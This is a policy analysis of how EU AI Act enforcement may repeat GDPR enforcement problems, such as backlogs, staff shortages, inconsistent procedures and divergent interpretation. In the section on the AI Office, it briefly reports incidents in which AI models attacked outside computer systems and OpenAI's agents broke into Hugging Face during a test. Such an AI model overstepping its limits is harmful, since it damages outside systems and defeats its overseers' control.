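Giving the AI Board the EDPB's powers would not solve this problem either. The EDPB settles only cross-border disputes, and one country's police use of facial recognition would usually be a domestic matter. It would also fall mainly under the EU's separate data protection directive for law enforcement, which gives the EDPB an advisory role but no power to settle disputes. To deal with the case that most worries Novelli and colleagues, the AI Board would need the power to take up a domestic case itself, which the EDPB does not have.

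The Act relies partly on independent national supervision. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told members of the European Parliament that countries must appoint their data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions, to supervise certain high-risk systems in areas such as border management and justice. This makes it harder for a government to choose a supervisor that will defer to it, but only if the authority is independent in practice as well as in law.

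Binding powers do not prevent every difference between countries. Under the GDPR, Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT when others did not, as Novelli and colleagues mention. They propose a coordination hub where the EU's various regulators could discuss AI and make decisions together.

The case for giving the AI Board binding power is therefore strongest for ordinary cross-border disputes. The Commission can already decide these disputes, but binding power would let national authorities decide them collectively through the Board instead.

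### The EDPB's place under the AI Act

Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, told the same members of Parliament in March 2026 that the EDPB "does not have any role" in enforcing the AI Act. The EDPB remains responsible for the GDPR's consistent application, including when an AI system processes personal data. It could therefore be voting on the recruitment tool under the GDPR while the Commission decides on it under the AI Act.

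The European Data Protection Supervisor has a larger role under the AI Act. It is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, so it is a full member of the group of market surveillance authorities as well as an observer on the AI Board. Several countries have also given their data protection authorities a role in enforcing the Act.

In Joint Opinion 1/2026, the EDPB and the EDPS asked the legislators to make the EDPB an observer on the AI Board too. They wanted it to attend whenever the AI Board discussed data protection, for instance in connection with the AI Office's planned regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new AI systems under supervision. They also wanted the Act to give the EDPB an advisory role in that sandbox.

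The legislators granted neither request. The Omnibus left Article 65 unchanged, so that article still names only the EDPS as an observer, and the new sandbox rules do not mention the EDPB. In December 2026 the Commission's page on the AI Board listed only the EDPS and the non-EU countries of the European Economic Area as observers.

The AI Board can still invite the EDPB to individual meetings. It may also be able to offer the EDPB a permanent seat without a change in the law. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reported that Moldova became an observer in 2026, although Article 65 does not mention Moldova.

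## Which GDPR enforcement problems could recur under the AI Act?

Staff shortages are already recurring under the AI Act. A backlog like Ireland's is less likely because national authorities do not have to wait for a lead authority, but a similar one could develop at the AI Office. Differences in procedure and interpretation will probably recur too, but nobody can observe them properly until the Act's main rules apply.

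It will take time to see which GDPR enforcement problems recur under the AI Act. The GDPR has been enforced for more than eight years, while the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules days before they were due to start. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that safety law already covers. Any claim about how national authorities will treat high-risk systems is therefore a prediction.

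### Cases pile up at a few authorities

Ireland has about 1% of the EU's population, but its data protection authority leads the cases against many large technology companies and has imposed €4.04 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018. The fine totals come from a study by the law firm DLA Piper, described in Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds*. In 2025, national authorities imposed €1.15 billion in fines, by the EDPB's count. Ireland and France accounted for nearly 90% of that, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*.

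The number of new cases at Ireland's Data Protection Commission is also growing faster than the number it concludes. The commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, up 12%. It noted that many complainants had used AI, which made the paperwork longer and more complex.

Most of those cases were domestic. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, the authority received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025 and concluded 208, which was 43% more than in 2024. It also sent other authorities 163 amicable resolutions, which are complaints the two sides have settled. Some of these may be among the 208, so it is unclear whether the cross-border backlog grew or shrank.

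Delay at a lead authority holds up everyone else, as the Meta advertising complaints showed.

The AI Act has no lead authority for AI systems, which removes the main cause of this problem but may create a different one. If a recruitment tool is on sale in all 27 EU countries, several authorities could investigate it at once, ask its maker for the same documents and reach different conclusions. The Union safeguard procedure can settle a dispute over a ban, but it does not stop authorities from duplicating each other's work before one of them imposes one.

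An AI system could also go uninvestigated if too many authorities wait for others to act. Testing a system is expensive, and if one country bans it and nobody objects, the other countries must follow. A small authority might therefore sensibly wait for a larger one to do the work.

Joint investigations would help with both problems. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can propose them with the Commission. But these investigations are voluntary, and no rule determines which authority leads.

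The Act concentrates supervision of general-purpose models even more than the GDPR concentrates its enforcement, since the AI Office is their only supervisor. The Office does not depend on the companies for jobs and tax revenue as Ireland does, but it belongs to the Commission, which has political concerns of its own. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided in September 2026 whether to step up AI regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

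The AI Office has at least started quickly. On 1 September 2026, a month after its powers began, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further about recent incidents in which their models had attacked outside computer systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

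Requests for information are an early step, and Ireland's delays mostly came later, while it was investigating and drafting decisions. Some politicians are already impatient, including Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Enforcement is difficult partly because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

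### Too few staff and too little money

The Irish authority had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million. The budget grew by roughly 4% from 2024, while new cases rose by 45%. Large fines do not pay for more investigators, because the money goes to the Irish state.

The EDPB is smaller still. According to *Clarity in action* (2026), its annual report for 2025, 47 people worked in its secretariat or supported it from within the EDPS. Its €8.8 million budget also had to cover meetings and translation. The secretariat drafts the binding decisions, and in 2025 it organised over 500 meetings and helped the EDPB fight 15 cases in the EU courts. Its head, Isabelle Vereecken, said that staffing levels "no longer match our real needs", even though she had secured an increase for 2026. She said she would advise her 2018 self to ask for more staff from the start.

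Many member states were late in naming the authorities responsible for applying the AI Act. By 2 August 2025, each had to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. Each also had to name a single contact point for the public and other countries.

Four counts show how slowly countries made these appointments. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national plans, covers the last days before the deadline. Euronews (2025) reported the count in September 2025, and Marcelin (2026) gave the total for March 2026 in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, has tracked the appointments country by country.

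| Date | Progress among the 27 member states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | 13 had not announced any authorities; 21 had not submitted a national law | *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* |
| September 2025 | 7 had a contact point on the Commission's list | Euronews |
| March 2026 | 8 had a contact point on the list | Marcelin |
| 17 June 2026 | 9 had named both types of authority, 12 had made partial progress and 6 had named none | Future of Life Institute |

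Three of the eight countries on the European Commission's list, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, appeared with a note that the national decision was not yet final. The list also omitted Denmark and Finland, although their laws naming a contact point were already in force. It was therefore a poor measure of how many countries were ready, but the June count, which was based on national laws, was not much better.

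*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* gives three reasons for the delays. In France, government bodies reportedly disagreed about how to divide the powers. Luxembourg had a bill before the deadline, but its parliament was still examining it. Germany held an early election. According to Schäfer, in *Bundesnetzagentur*, the German law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, and gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy.

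Postponing the high-risk rules makes these delays less harmful. An authority appointed in mid-2026 has more than a year to hire and train people before it must check recruitment software. But the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and a country without an authority has nobody to enforce them.

Most countries are assigning AI Act enforcement to existing regulators. That saves time, but it can give those regulators more work without many more staff. Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament that the EDPS, which supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, had set up a separate AI unit by moving officers from other units and recruiting some new ones. The EDPS was also running a trial sandbox, partly to find out whether it had the staff and technical skills to offer a full one.

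The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times later reported that the office's AI safety unit had about 40 people, which may be the same team.

The evaluation unit's 36 staff are not directly comparable with Ireland's 295, because the Irish figure includes people who answer calls and advise schools, while the AI Office has other units. The evaluation unit also has far fewer companies to watch. But it must examine some of the most complicated software in the world, and the companies that make it compete for the same specialists and can pay much more.

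Without enough specialists, the AI Office has to trust more of what companies tell it. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reported that the groups asked EU leaders to fund the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

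### National procedures differ

The GDPR sets out which authority decides a cross-border case, but it leaves much of the procedure to national law. National rules have differed on when a complaint is admissible and when the complainant and the company can comment. A lead authority may therefore handle a complaint in a way that the authority that received it would not accept. The disagreement between Belgium and Austria over the VRT complaint was partly about such procedural differences.

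Critics have blamed the one-stop-shop for delays and inconsistent standards, as Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* notes. In response, the European Parliament and Council adopted a procedural regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518*, on 26 November 2025. It changes cross-border cases as follows.

1. Every authority applies the same test of whether a complaint is admissible, wherever the person files it.
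2. An authority can close a complaint early, for example if the company has already put things right and the complainant does not object.
3. In a straightforward case, the authorities can choose a simpler form of cooperation, and the lead authority should finish within 12 months.
4. In other cases, the lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues, so they can comment before it writes a draft decision. It should finish its investigation within 15 months, though it can extend this for a complex case.
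5. The company and the complainant can see the preliminary findings and respond to them.
6. The lead authority then circulates its draft decision. If it revises the draft and raises new points, the complainant gets another three to six weeks to comment in writing.

eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* is the source for the time limits, and McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* is the source for the extra weeks for complainants.

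The summary of key issues could make the most difference. Other authorities have often learned only from the draft decision that the lead authority had left out something they considered essential, such as sensitive data in the Meta cases. An early summary lets them ask for it to be included while the investigation is still open.

The regulation applies from 2 April 2027, and only to cases that begin after that date, so the first 15-month limit will expire in July 2028 at the earliest. It is unclear how already understaffed authorities will meet the new deadlines, particularly as they must spend more time hearing both sides.

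The AI Act has no comparable set of rules for national investigations. Its deadlines for disputes start only once an authority has acted, and none requires a market surveillance authority to finish an investigation.

Complainants have weaker rights under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Under the GDPR, an authority must tell them the outcome, and they can go to court if it does not deal with their complaint. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority need only take the complaint into account in its work, following its own procedures. Someone who thinks an AI system unfairly rejected their job application might get a reasoned reply in one country and only an acknowledgement in another.

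The lack of common rules should cause less delay under the AI Act than it did under the GDPR, because authorities do not need to agree on a draft decision before acting. They will still need one another's help, for instance when the maker of a system keeps its records in another country. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets them request information and enforcement measures from each other.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that national officials were struggling to coordinate across regulators with different structures, resources and approaches. The officials hoped that the contact points and more coordination at EU level would help, but saw no quick solution.

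Coordination can be hard even within one country. According to the Future of Life Institute, Ireland has named 15 market surveillance authorities and the Netherlands plans to have ten, while Cyprus has given the whole job to its communications commissioner. In Ireland, a bank's recruitment software could concern both the central bank and the data protection authority. The problem largely disappears for general-purpose models, where the Commission follows one procedure for the whole EU.

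### Authorities read the law differently

The size of fines is a weak measure of how strict authorities are. Based on totals from Hayes Solicitors, Slovakia imposed 542 fines in 2025, averaging about €865, while Ireland imposed four, averaging €133 million. The gap is mainly due to the companies involved, such as TikTok, which Ireland hosts and Slovakia does not.

Disputes over the same case are better evidence. Other authorities objected in unusually strong language to the Irish authority's view that Meta could rely on contract as the legal basis for its advertising. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the objection that this view "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument".

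Critics of the EDPB disagree about what it does wrong. Some think it corrects lenient authorities too rarely and too late. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, it adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, although the number of one-stop-shop procedures rose by about a third between those years. Its decisions on Meta came years after the complaints.

The EDPB responds that authorities now agree more often. For example, the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 for sending Europeans' data to China. It reported that the other authorities had reached consensus on the case, so the EDPB did not need to intervene. Earlier binding decisions may have contributed to this consensus by showing the Irish authority what its counterparts would accept. If so, the number of binding decisions understates the EDPB's influence. But a case can still take years, even if the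 authorities agree at the end.

Other critics complain that the EDPB's guidance leaves companies uncertain. Their main example is its December 2024 opinion on AI models, which the Irish authority had requested. The EDPB said that a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous and that a developer can rely on "legitimate interests" to train one, but that both depend on the circumstances. It also listed measures that could help a developer comply.

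In *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz objects that a company could follow the whole list and still face a huge fine. He argues that an AI start-up might avoid the EU because of that risk. He would prefer safe harbours, in which a regulator promises not to act against companies that meet clear conditions.

Barczentewicz traces the problem to the authorities' narrow mandate. Their job is to protect personal data, and nobody holds them responsible for the effects on economic growth or free expression. He suggests transferring their power to impose penalties to politically accountable officials or to regulators with a broader mandate, or requiring the authorities to persuade an ordinary court to impose a penalty.

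His point about uncertainty is strong, since the opinion leaves the hardest questions to individual cases, but he offers no evidence of how much investment this has deterred. A safe harbour would also protect companies less than the name suggests, because the EDPB cannot bind the courts and people can still sue a company that has broken the GDPR.

The EDPB responded to the wider complaint about clarity in July 2025 with its Helsinki Statement, which promised simpler guidance and more contact with the organisations it affects. It has since asked companies which templates they need, and in 2025 it published five plain-language summaries of its guidelines. These templates and summaries will help small businesses with routine paperwork, but AI developers cannot use them to determine whether their models are lawful. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, insisted that simplification must not become deregulation.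 The Irish authority described the AI opinion as harmonised across Europe and used it in supervising how large technology companies train their models.

More and earlier rulings on actual cases would partly satisfy both groups, because they would correct lenient authorities and show companies what the law allows.

The AI Act offers companies more certainty in one respect. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that follows official European technical standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. This is close to the safe harbour Barczentewicz wants, but the standards are late, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The codes of practice serve a similar purpose for general-purpose models, but following them does not create the same legal presumption.

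The Act also moves some way towards his idea of accountable enforcers with broader aims. The Commission answers to the European Parliament and must consider growth as well as safety. In Hungary, the market surveillance authority is the minister for enterprise development. Such an enforcer may weigh the economic costs of a decision more carefully than a data protection authority would. It may also find it harder to act against a company that the government wants to attract, even though the Act requires impartiality.

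National authorities are likely to interpret the law differently again, perhaps more often than under the GDPR. Data protection authorities share a profession and a single main law, while the authorities chosen under the AI Act come from different fields. Italy has chosen its cybersecurity agency and Lithuania its communications regulator, while Denmark's authorities include its data protection authority and its court administration. These bodies could easily disagree about when a system on the high-risk list poses so little risk that it is exempt from the high-risk rules.
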